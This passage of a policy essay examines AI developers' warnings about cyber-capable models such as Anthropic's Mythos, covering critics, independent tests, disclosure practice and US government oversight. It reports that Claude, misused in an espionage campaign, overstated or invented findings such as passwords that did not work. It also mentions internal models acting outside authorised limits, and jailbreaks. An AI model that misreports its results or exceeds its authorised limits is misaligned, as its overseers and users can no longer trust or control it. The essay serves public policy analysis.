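| 10 − 8 = 2 | 5 | 3 | Only the honest one |
| 10 − 8 = 2 | 5 | 6 | Both |
| 10 − 3 = 7 | 5 | 6 | Only the exaggerating one |

In the last row, attacks would cost the honest developer only 3, and the signal is reversed. The developer with the better product sells it because it has more sales to lose, while the one with the ordinary product can give up its smaller sales to look responsible. Withholding is therefore convincing only if developers expect to bear much of the damage their models do. At present, most of that damage would fall on the victims, who may struggle even to trace an attack to a particular model.

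Withholding a model can also cost a developer less than it seems, because scarcity may raise demand and the developer can still charge selected customers. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at five times its existing flagship for partners who had used up their free credits. It did give up general sales for about two months, which lends its warning some credibility, but the loss of revenue is too ambiguous to settle whether the warning was true.

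### The charge of marketing

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for warnings that inflate a technology's power just as advertisements do. Fierce Network's *Is Anthropic's Mythos a cybersecurity breakthrough, or just 'criti-hype'?* applied the word to Anthropic, on the grounds that customers frightened by a product may pay to have it on their own side. Richard Windsor, an analyst quoted in the article, guessed that Mythos was simply unfinished and that Anthropic was trying it out on friendly customers. He recalled that people had also thought OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release in 2019, but that its eventual release did no great harm.

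Windsor predicted that Anthropic would declare Mythos safe and sell it to everyone just before it next needed to raise money. The prediction was about half right. Anthropic put Fable 5, its safeguarded model in the same class as Mythos, on general sale about a week after filing for its IPO, but limited the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small group.

The most detailed criticism is flyingpenguin's blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, written six days after the launch. Anthropic had told the public that Mythos had found "thousands" of serious vulnerabilities, but flyingpenguin could not find that number in the model's 244-page system card, which had seven pages on cybersecurity. The post cites a Tom's Hardware report that the figure rested on 198 manually reviewed findings.

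The blog also criticises Anthropic's main demonstration, in which Mythos wrote working exploits for the Firefox browser in 181 of 250 trials. Anthropic had removed some of the browser's most important defences for the test. An earlier Claude model had found the bugs, and Mozilla had already fixed them. When Anthropic left out the two easiest bugs, the success rate fell from 72.4% to 4.4%.

At that point no outsider had reproduced the results, and the blog complained that no partner had confirmed a specific finding. It called Project Glasswing "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies were shaping public policy to suit themselves. Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in credits to use the product they were endorsing, and only $4 million in cash to open-source security groups. On this view, the warning helped established companies by making Anthropic look indispensable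 and giving its partners access that smaller rivals lacked.

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, objects that little about Mythos was new. Anthropic had already credited an earlier model, Opus 4.6, with finding more than 500 unknown vulnerabilities. On one well-known benchmark, Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, which he considers solid but ordinary progress. He recommends that people "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone verifies them independently.

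There are good replies to parts of this. A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false, and a developer that fears regulation also has a motive to understate the danger. The most damaging facts about the Firefox test came from Anthropic itself, which wrote in the system card that nearly every success depended on the same two bugs. A company interested only in frightening people would have left that out. The critics also made mistakes. The blog says the system card has no baseline for comparison, then quotes its comparisons with older models. Newport cites the head of Hugging Face and the security company AISLE as separate witnesses, but both were describing the same AISLE experiment, as a reader pointed out beneath his article.

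The complaint about incumbents is harder to dismiss because it could be right even if the warning was entirely true. Giving a dangerous tool first to the companies that maintain the most widely used software is a sensible way to protect the public, but it also favours those companies. That is an objection to how Anthropic shared the model and has no bearing on what the model could do.

Newport's rule also has a drawback. An early warning is valuable mainly because it gives defenders time to prepare, and waiting for outsiders to test the model uses up some of that time. A hospital that ignores every warning until someone verifies it won't be misled by hype, but it may start preparing too late.

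### What independent tests of Mythos found

Anthropic claimed that Mythos was much better than earlier models both at finding vulnerabilities and at exploiting them. The evidence for exploitation is stronger.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished it before. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. On expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025, it succeeded 73% of the time.

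Mythos failed a different exercise that simulated an industrial plant. In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the company network exercise in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial plant exercise in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale, completed the company network exercise in 3 of 10 attempts.

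These tests confirm that Mythos could carry out a long attack without human help, but only under easy conditions. The simulated attacker started with access to the network, no defenders were on duty, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended organisation. Its results support Anthropic's warning more strongly for small companies with weak security than for banks.

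*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, which uses AI to find and fix vulnerabilities, describes a test of discovery. AISLE gave small, cheap models the code that contained some of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. All eight models, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (the fragments of text by which developers charge for use), spotted the flaw Anthropic had emphasized most, in the operating system FreeBSD. Most of the models failed on a subtler flaw in another system, OpenBSD, but one worked it out completely.

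Finding a flaw in the right piece of code is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a reply to the sceptics, points out that the models were told a lot in advance, including hints about what to look for. The models were also prone to false alarms. After a reader's challenge, Fort gave six models the corrected FreeBSD code three times each, and they still reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs. To answer the first objection, he later had cheap models scan the full code of FreeBSD and OpenBSD, and he reports in *System Over Model* that they found real bugs without such help. AISLE sells a competing service, so its evidence needs the same caution as Anthropic's.

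AISLE's results, which critics used to play down the danger, could equally support a more alarming conclusion. If cheap, freely available models can find many of the same vulnerabilities, Mythos is less special than Anthropic claimed, and criminals may already have much of the capability the company was warning about. The results weaken Anthropic's claims about its product more than its warning about the danger, and they suggest that withholding Mythos protected the public less than the company implied.

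Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) gathered the public evidence and combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index. On that index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had judged the two models equal based on tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos.

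Epoch AI was less sure about discovery. The number of serious vulnerabilities on public record across 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

Companies that used Mythos mostly praised it. Mozilla thought it was as good as an elite security researcher, though it found no new kinds of vulnerability. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Both companies were Anthropic's partners in Glasswing, and Palo Alto Networks sells security products. Mythos found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, but reported four more that were not real. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence"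 that it found problems better than the AI tools the project had used before.

Curl is an unusually hard test because earlier tools had already removed the easier bugs. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos was a large advance in exploiting vulnerabilities, and that its advantage in finding them probably lay in fewer false positives and better judgement of which flaws mattered. So the warning was substantially right about the model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities, but how much better the model was at finding them remains unproven. The warning did not cover how the model would perform against active defenders.

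### The espionage report and its critics

A report of observed misuse is harder to check than a claim about a model, because other people can test the model again but can't repeat the attack. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a group it labelled GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to spy on companies and governments. Its 13-page report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), contains few facts that an outsider could verify.

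| What Anthropic claimed | What it published in support |
|---|---|
| A Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible | No reasons in the report |
| The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful | The types of organisation, but no names |
| Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work | A description of how fast requests arrived, and two example timelines comparing hours of work by Claude with minutes of human review |
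| It was the first documented large-scale attack with little human involvement | Anthropic's own judgement |

The company also included details that made the attack less impressive. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The attackers had to check everything, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But the public summary first said that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, which made the attack sound hundreds of times faster than it was. The next day, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

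Many security researchers complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that other organisations can look for in their own records. Without them, according to *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, defenders could not tell whether the same group had attacked them too. The article contrasts the report with a recent advisory on Chinese espionage from American and allied agencies, which included detailed indicators.

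Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, said Anthropic's report had no "actionable intelligence" and described familiar methods that existing defences could detect. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called it "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get such cooperation from models that often refuse everyone else.

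Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, replied to some of this in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research laboratories but did not want to make them public. It suspected China because of the choice of targets, overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, and other evidence he could not disclose. The attackers had also kept office hours and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday.

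Klein also made the campaign sound less autonomous than the headline did. People had built the software that directed Claude, which he called the hardest part of the system, and they reviewed Claude's work before it moved to the next stage. He estimated that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without Claude. The figure of 80% to 90% covers only "tactical" work, so it appears to exclude building that software. A reader who saw only the percentage would underestimate how much the humans did.

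Jen Easterly, a former head of America's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but said defenders still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had stepped in, or how reliable the results were. These gaps matter more than the suspicion about Anthropic's motive, since a company with nothing to gain from the warning could have left out the same details.

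Later evidence supports the general pattern more strongly than it supports this particular case. One argument against the report was that AI agents could not yet complete many-step tasks without human help, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. The AI Security Institute's tests weakened that argument within five months, though they used a newer model and took place in a laboratory. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues cyberattacks, lists the campaign and attributes it to a "likely China nexus" actor, but its entry closely follows Anthropic's account, so it is not independent confirmation.

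Anthropic has since analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that skill in coordinating AI tools now distinguished the most dangerous users better than technical knowledge did. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that every class of attacker the company had investigated was now working the way GTG-1002 had. These conclusions still rest on the company's own records, but this time it published indicators of compromise. It could also cite an outside source for part of one case, a Russian espionage campaign, because Microsoft had separately described in July a method that the same attackers used against hotel guests. The later report is therefore easier to check than the one on GTG-1002, which suggests that the critics' main complaint was fair and that a developer could have met it.

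### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a company can spend $1 million on preparations that would prevent a $10 million loss from an attack. It should prepare whenever it thinks the chance of an attack is above one in ten. If developers issue ten warnings and four are true, the company should act on all ten. If developers then add 50 false warnings to attract attention, only 4 of the 60, or about 7%, would be true, so the company should ignore them all, including the four true ones.

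A developer that exaggerates its warnings gets all the publicity, but every developer shares the loss of trust, so each has too little reason to avoid exaggerating.

Defenders can also believe a warning and spend money on the wrong threat. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) cites Verizon's finding that about a quarter of attacks on companies with fewer than 1,000 employees exploited a vulnerability. A small company could end up less safe if it responded to the Mythos warning by buying tools to find software flaws and neglected passwords and staff training to fund them.

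Anthropic's own records support this. In its September report, Anthropic said that AI speeding up every stage of an attack is a greater risk than AI writing exploits at scale, which is what commentators focus on. The cyber misuse it had found involved its ordinary models, not Mythos or Fable.

A false alarm does less damage if the advice that comes with it is useful anyway. After testing Mythos, the AI Security Institute recommended regular security updates, strict access controls and thorough logging. These measures also protect against human attackers, so an organisation that followed the advice would have wasted little even if Mythos had turned out to be harmless.

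### What would make a warning checkable

A developer could let an outside body test the model before the announcement and publish whatever it finds. This comes closer to Spence's costly signal than withholding does, because a bluffing developer risks being publicly contradicted while an honest one risks little. The tester should say exactly which version it examined, since two versions called Mythos Preview performed quite differently. The tester also needs some assurance that it won't lose access to the next model if its verdict is harsh.

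A developer should state the limits of its tests as prominently as the results. Anthropic did disclose in its system card, in a passage flyingpenguin quotes, that the networks Mythos had beaten were weakly secured and lacked common defensive tools, but few people who read only the headlines would have known that.

Outsiders need evidence from the attack to judge a developer's report of misuse it has observed. A defender that finds a published indicator in its own records learns that the attackers are real and that it may be a victim. Sharing indicators privately lets some experts check the report, but everyone else has to trust those experts, who may not be free to say what they saw. An independent investigator could also inspect the developer's logs, as METR and Redwood Research did after the Hugging Face breach. Preferably, the developer would not choose which dates the investigator examines.

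Developers should also say how sure they are, in numbers where possible. "High confidence" could mean 75% or 99%. With a number, anyone can later score the forecast by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A developer that gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If it says 80% every time and the events happen only half the time, it averages 0.34. It would have done better by admitting ignorance and always saying 50%, which scores 0.25.

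A developer's forecast can be scored only if it names an event and a date, which OpenAI's December 2025 prediction did not. A warning can also look false because it led to precautions that prevented the attacks. By September 2026 Anthropic had found no malicious cyber operations that used Mythos or Fable. That could mean that it had exaggerated the danger, or that restricting access and adding safeguards had worked. It is therefore fairer to score developers on what they say their models can do than on how many attacks follow, because others can test those claims whatever precautions the developer takes.

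Independent rankings can help readers judge a developer's claims. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort cites a ranking by UC Berkeley researchers that put his company first in three of eight categories of AI vulnerability discovery. He has an obvious interest in citing it, but readers can check the public record behind it, which they could not do with Anthropic's claim of "thousands" of vulnerabilities.

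### Whether a mandate would improve accuracy

A developer is harder to accuse of marketing when the law requires it to report a danger. But it still chooses most of the words, and legal penalties can distort its judgement. Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability p that a danger is real, and it faces a penalty F for keeping quiet about a real danger and G for raising a false alarm. It will warn if p × F is greater than (1 − p) × G, or equivalently if p is above G / (F + G).

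If the penalty for staying silent about a real threat (F) is 9 and the penalty for a false alarm (G) is 1, the developer warns whenever the probability that the threat is real is above 10%. If the law punishes only silence, G is zero and the developer is safest reporting everything. That may suit a regulator with staff to sort through the reports, but it would soon overwhelm a hospital's staff. Heavy penalties for false alarms would make developers wait until they were nearly certain.

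California's law punishes missed reports and misleading statements but tolerates honest mistakes. This gives developers a slight incentive to over-report, though the law's small fines and narrow definitions weaken it. The law does not prescribe how developers must test their models, so two companies can publish reports with the same headings but results that nobody can compare.

Uniformity would be more useful if it extended to the tests. If every developer had to report the same measurements, along with the model version and test conditions, outsiders could compare companies and see whose claims had held up over several years. A common test can still have a flaw that skews every developer's results, such as a lack of active defenders. A mandate would improve accuracy most if it gave an independent body the right to rerun the tests and inspect the logs, because developers would then expect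 someone to catch a false claim.

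## Who should be told, and in how much detail

A developer must decide whether to disclose a danger, whom to tell and how much to tell them, though debates about voluntary and mandated warning often treat these as a single decision. A developer can warn officials without warning the public. Anthropic told senior officials about Mythos in private before the public learned of the model from a leak. It is also consistent to want developers to report every dangerous capability to the government within days but never publish the method behind an attack.

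### What each recipient can do with a warning

| Recipient | What it can do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Update devices, press organisations to prepare, judge whether developers and officials are acting well | Criminals read the warning too, and people may panic or stop listening |
| Governments | Test the model and its rivals, alert essential services, warn allies | Officials may leak the news, overreact, or want the capability for their own spying |
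| Software makers | Repair the flaws that the model has found | They may sit on the report |
| Likely targets, such as hospitals | Patch sooner, isolate weak systems, watch for intruders | Many lack the staff to act, and there are too many of them to keep a secret |
| Rival developers | Check their own models, block the same attackers and jailbreaks | They may copy the capability or speed up their own work |

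Governments have the widest choice of responses. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) suggests that officials could order tests of similar models to see how widespread a danger is, or require the developer to protect its model better against theft. Software makers can do the most about a specific flaw but very little about a general danger.

A warning should protect likely targets, but a developer can hardly tell them all in confidence. Suppose each organisation that hears a secret has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. If the developer tells n organisations, the probability that it stays secret is 0.99ⁿ, which is 95% for five organisations, 61% for 50 and 13% for 200. Project Glasswing was about as large as the last two groups, with about 50 members at its launch and about 200 after it expanded. A developer that wants to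 warn every hospital should therefore include only details it would be willing to make public.

Warnings are also useful to rival developers, because an attacker banned from one developer's service can open an account with another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an agreement under which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and its other members can share information about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use it. In 2024 O'Brien and colleagues found that companies hesitated to share test results with each other because they feared leaking trade secrets and breaking competition law. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, considers the fear about competition law largely unfounded, since American competition authorities have long accepted the sharing of technical data about cyber threats. That argument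 works for data about an attacker, but it is less reassuring for test results on an unreleased model, from which competitors could learn a good deal about a future product.

### Information hazards and grades of detail

An information hazard is the risk that spreading true information helps someone do harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named the idea in 2011, pointed out that the information need not be detailed, because just drawing attention to a possibility can prompt someone to try it. Still, more detail usually increases the risk.

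| What the developer says | What defenders gain | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| The risk has risen | A reason to bring forward routine work | Perhaps some encouragement |
| This model can carry out these kinds of attack, according to these tests | A sense of how urgent the danger is and which defences matter | The name of a model worth stealing or tricking |
| Attackers have used the model, and they left these traces | A way to find intruders in their own records | News that someone has noticed them |
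| This program has a flaw in this component | A chance to switch it off or, if a patch exists, repair it | A place to look |
| Here is the working exploit or jailbreak | For the maker, a way to reproduce the problem and check the repair | A finished weapon |

O'Brien and colleagues argue that defenders have time to prepare as long as attackers either don't know about a capability or can't get hold of a model that has it. They would therefore limit even the news that a capability exists to those who need to know. This is sensible if the model would be easy to steal. It makes less sense for a model on general sale, whose users can discover its abilities by trying it, or for a well-guarded model, which attackers cannot use however much they read about it. In both cases, publicly stating what the model can do would do little harm.

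Sharing details is riskier when a warning identifies a flaw that nobody has repaired. Naming the faulty component used to give an attacker only a hint, but AISLE's experiment showed that even small, cheap models could spot a serious flaw when given the right piece of code. Attackers can now use AI to write an exploit for a newly discovered flaw within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). The security company Mandiant said in March that patches arrived an average of seven days after exploits. Before a patch exists, the software's maker has far more use for the details than any other defender. Once it exists, everyone who runs the software needs to know enough to install it quickly.

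Deciding who should see the traces of an attack is harder. Publishing them helps victims find intruders but also prompts the intruders to change their methods. A short delay would avoid much of that harm if the developer used it to close the intruders' accounts and contact known victims.

A developer can also withhold details now and provide evidence later that it was telling the truth. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models have found, with 7,349 entries by 2 November 2026. Each entry begins as a hash, a string of characters computed from the description of the flaw. Nobody can feasibly recover the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and check whether it matches. This partly addresses the complaint that outsiders could not check Anthropic's claim to have found "thousands" of vulnerabilities. A match shows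 that Anthropic wrote the description before the hash appeared, but not that the flaw was real. Some of the listed dates also precede the hash and come from the company's own records, so the hash can't confirm them.

### How software makers learn of flaws

The software industry has an established practice for deciding who is told about a flaw and when, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and sets a deadline, by convention 90 days, after which the finder may publish it even if no patch exists. This gives the maker time to fix the flaw without letting it suppress the report indefinitely. If the maker does not reply, or many products share the flaw, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated disclosures since 1988.

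The deadline causes friction. According to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice*, Google disclosed a flaw in 2015 before Microsoft had patched it, and Microsoft accused Google of wanting a "gotcha" moment. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows 14 more days if the maker is close to a fix, but sets a target of seven days if attackers are already exploiting a critical flaw. After a patch appears, Anthropic generally waits 45 days before publishing the full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch.

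AI is straining this system. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 possible findings. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed about 94% of them. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, and maintainers had patched 629, about one in eight. Many of the reports are recent, and maintainers may reasonably leave some of the flaws unfixed. But a deadline designed for occasional reports works badly when thousands arrive together, because it can pass before anyone has had time to fix the flaws.

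### Why a capability is not like a flaw

The procedure for software flaws, with a private report, a fixed period of secrecy and then publication, suits dangerous models less well. The maker of flawed software can repair it for everyone, but the systems that a capable model threatens belong to millions of different owners. The developer can restrict its own model, but this does not repair any of those systems or stop a rival from building a similar model.

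Project Glasswing was an attempt to get around this problem by using one capability to compile a long list of flaws that software makers could patch. The list is never complete, because programmers keep writing new code. Many attacks also use stolen passwords or deceive staff, which patches don't prevent.

The period of secrecy therefore has no natural end. Someone who finds a software flaw can publish it when the patch is ready, but a developer has no equivalent sign that hospitals are ready for a new model. In practice, the period ends when attackers get a comparable model, and the developer giving the warning doesn't control when that happens. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale within weeks of the Mythos announcement.

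Jailbreaks fit the software procedure much better because the developer can usually fix them centrally, but developers often drop its deadline. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI's reward programme for jailbreaks puts every prompt and finding under a non-disclosure agreement, and that Anthropic's agreement for weapons-related jailbreaks covers even those it has already fixed. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may not be free to tell the others. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, but it still depends on developers being willing to respond.

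### The 2024 proposal for dual-use capabilities

O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts from government, industry and research, then tried to adapt the software procedure to dual-use capabilities. They define these as capabilities that pose a serious risk to security or public safety but may also help defenders. They divide the work among three groups. Finders, mostly developers and outside testers, discover the capability. A coordinator, preferably a government office, receives and sorts their reports. Defenders, such as government agencies, AI companies and security firms, then act on the reports.

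In their example, a developer discovers partway through training a model that the model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure without help. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps defend civilian networks. CISA repeats the test and informs the National Security Council while the developer tightens its security. Agencies then use the model to find flaws in power, water and other systems so that operators can patch them. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its cyberattacks achieve little.

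The story relies on the developer staying a year ahead and on operators patching what the agencies find. Mythos's lead was much shorter, and Anthropic's own figures show that patching can be slow. The proposal would still give defenders more time, since they would hear of the danger during training instead of shortly before release.

O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to require developers of the most capable models to report, and to give legal protection to those who did. They warned that if the law defined reportable capabilities vaguely, companies might both over-report to avoid penalties and under-report for fear that the protections wouldn't cover them. They expected between 100 and 1,000 reports a year and estimated that the coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year.

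By December 2026 the United States had built some of this system, but not its central part. An executive order by President Joe Biden had required developers to report some test results, but Donald Trump rescinded it in 2025. California now protects some whistleblowers and collects summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of models, and a federal body tests new models by agreement with their developers. The federal clearinghouse handles software flaws, not model capabilities. The government has therefore taken on the larger job, because Anthropic alone can find tens of thousands of possible flaws in a year, while only five to ten companies were likely to send most of the capability reports.

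### Glasswing's confidentiality terms

Project Glasswing showed that a private arrangement can also keep a warning from people who need it. The roughly 50 organisations with access to Mythos Preview agreed to confidentiality terms when they joined. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote to Dario Amodei that these terms stopped members from telling others about critical flaws they found. He argued that a large hospital with access to Mythos should be free to alert smaller hospitals that used similar software, after suitable vetting. He also argued that no contract should prevent an organisation from warning others about urgent risks, and he asked OpenAI to allow the same freedom in its programme for vetted defenders.

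Anthropic disputed part of this. Babu (2026), in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, quotes a spokesperson who denied that there was ever a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement and said partners had asked for the protections. They had wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them. That fear is reasonable, since a company that admits to a serious flaw before fixing it invites attacks. It justifies keeping a partner's own weaknesses secret, but it doesn't justify withholding news of a flaw in software that thousands of others use.

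In May 2026 Anthropic changed the terms to let partners share findings, tools and code with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public, as long as they follow responsible disclosure norms. The new terms don't require partners to share anything, so a small hospital still depends on a larger one choosing to warn it.

Gottheimer claimed some of the credit. His office's press release of 18 May, *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), says that Anthropic acted after his letter. But Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that he sent the letter that same day, and according to Babu, Anthropic had begun telling partners about the change the week before. If these dates are right, the letter may have prompted the public announcement, but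 it cannot have caused the decision. Financial regulators had also been pressing privately for the findings to be shared outside the programme, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

Tews (2026), in *AI Cybersecurity Can't Wait for Washington*, sees the change as proof that industry should lead and government should follow, because a company noticed the problem and corrected it faster than an agency could have. Anthropic did act within six weeks, but it was correcting its own contracts while regulators were complaining, so the episode is at least as good an argument for outside pressure.

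### Voluntary testing by the US government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models for the federal government. It made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the models can do. Some of the work can take place in classified settings.

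These tests address a weakness of voluntary warning, because officials no longer have to rely on the developer's description of its model. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, propose building on them by having developers let CAISI test each notable model two or three weeks before general release. CAISI would pass any alarming result to CISA, which could use an existing emergency fund to help local governments and companies prepare. Ball and Frazier doubt that the president has the legal power to compel such tests, but think companies would agree to them in order to avoid blame for a later attack and prevent a compulsory scheme.

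The plan needs no new law, but two of its steps are uncertain. To open the fund, CISA would have to find that a "specific significant incident" is likely to occur imminently. Ball and Frazier think the mass release of a dangerous model would probably qualify, but a release makes many unspecified attacks more likely, which is not obviously a specific incident. The plan also relies on companies fearing blame if they skip the tests, and that works only if the public can find out which ones did. NIST says the agreements are meant, among other things, to improve products and understanding within government, but it does not promise to publish the results.

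The executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), goes further in the same direction. It directs agencies to create a classified test of cyber capability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer such a model to the government for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Software makers conventionally get 90 days to repair a single flaw, so most of the patching would have to happen after the partners received the model.

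### The clearinghouse

The same order told the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA and CISA. The White House launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle. Companies and agencies that volunteer can use it to avoid searching for the same flaws twice, confirm that reported flaws are real and decide which to patch first. Gold (2026) reports in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that officials declined to name the companies taking part.

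Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that such a body could "convert AI noise into defensive signal" if it removed duplicates, checked reports before they reached overworked maintainers and sent the fixes to everyone affected. The government can also say which patches are most urgent, because it knows things that maintainers don't, such as which industries foreign spies are targeting. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, thought the government had an important job in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it.

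The same experts had serious doubts. Researchers who don't take part will keep searching wherever they like and reporting directly to software makers. Moussouris said CERT/CC, which was to handle reports, had too few analysts for a programme of this size, and that the Treasury lacked the trust CERT/CC and CISA had built over decades. A central store of unpatched flaws would also be extremely valuable to a thief. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the company Corridor, saw no need for the clearinghouse, since Congress had already given CISA the job before the administration cut the agency's staff.

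The Internet Governance Project expects another central body to fail in the same way as an earlier federal scheme for automatically sharing the technical traces of attacks. Participation in that scheme fell by 65% from its peak in 2020, leaving 18 federal and 87 other participants in 2024, and one private platform supplied 89% of the public collection. Many recipients ignored the data because it lacked the context they needed to act. The group also regards the 30-day arrangement for new models as gatekeeping that would slow defenders and give officials power over who gets access. It would prefer developers to give their models directly to the people who run and repair software, as Anthropic did through Glasswing.

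The earlier scheme's record is a good reason to doubt that many companies will join a voluntary federal hub. But that scheme shared traces of attacks, while Gold Eagle handles flaws, and a confirmed flaw with a proposed patch gives a maintainer much more usable information. Glasswing is also an awkward model of decentralised disclosure, because Anthropic chose the members and the original terms kept their findings inside the group. The Internet Governance Project concedes that this "club governance" needs to change. Its worry about gatekeeping seemed more justified after 12 June, when the government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models ten days after promising a voluntary system.

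### Whether a private report to government is enough

A public warning might seem unnecessary if officials hear about every dangerous model. The government can test the model and quietly alert the organisations at risk, without tipping off criminals, causing panic or giving the developer free advertising.

This argument depends on officials passing the warning on to everyone who needs it. They called in the large banks after Anthropic's warning about Mythos, but there are far more small hospitals and water companies to reach. The June order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, yet Stamos says the administration has frozen many of the agency's partnerships with infrastructure operators. The argument also depends on officials wanting every flaw repaired. The NSA protects American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, which gives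 it a reason to keep some flaws secret.

The public cannot tell whether officials are responding correctly, even when they are. After the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5, outsiders had no good way to know whether the government had overreacted to the jailbreak or Anthropic was playing down a real danger. Members of Congress can face the same difficulty. Rep. Greg Casar (2026) complained in a letter that Anthropic had not released its logs or fully answered most of his questions about the incidents it disclosed in July, including how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised limits. Legislators who know only that something frightening exists cannot write a sensible law about it. Rep. Ted Lieu made this point in a 2024 interview cited by O'Brien and colleagues, saying he would need to know what the threat was.

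The public needs test results that someone independent has checked, because a vague warning that the risk has risen gives people nothing to judge. A developer can publish those results without revealing an unpatched flaw or a working exploit. The objection that disclosure could help attackers therefore supports publishing results while keeping methods private.

Private reporting also lacks the deadline that makes secrecy tolerable in software, where a company that receives a private report knows the finder will eventually publish it. Nobody is due to publish the confidential incident reports that AI developers file in California. O'Brien and colleagues wanted private reports to give defenders time before a capability became public, so they saw secrecy as temporary. Anthropic has committed to showing federal officials its threat reports before publishing them, according to SC Media. A law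 could require the same order for dangerous capabilities, with an immediate report to officials and a public summary after a fixed period, unless the officials openly asked for more time.

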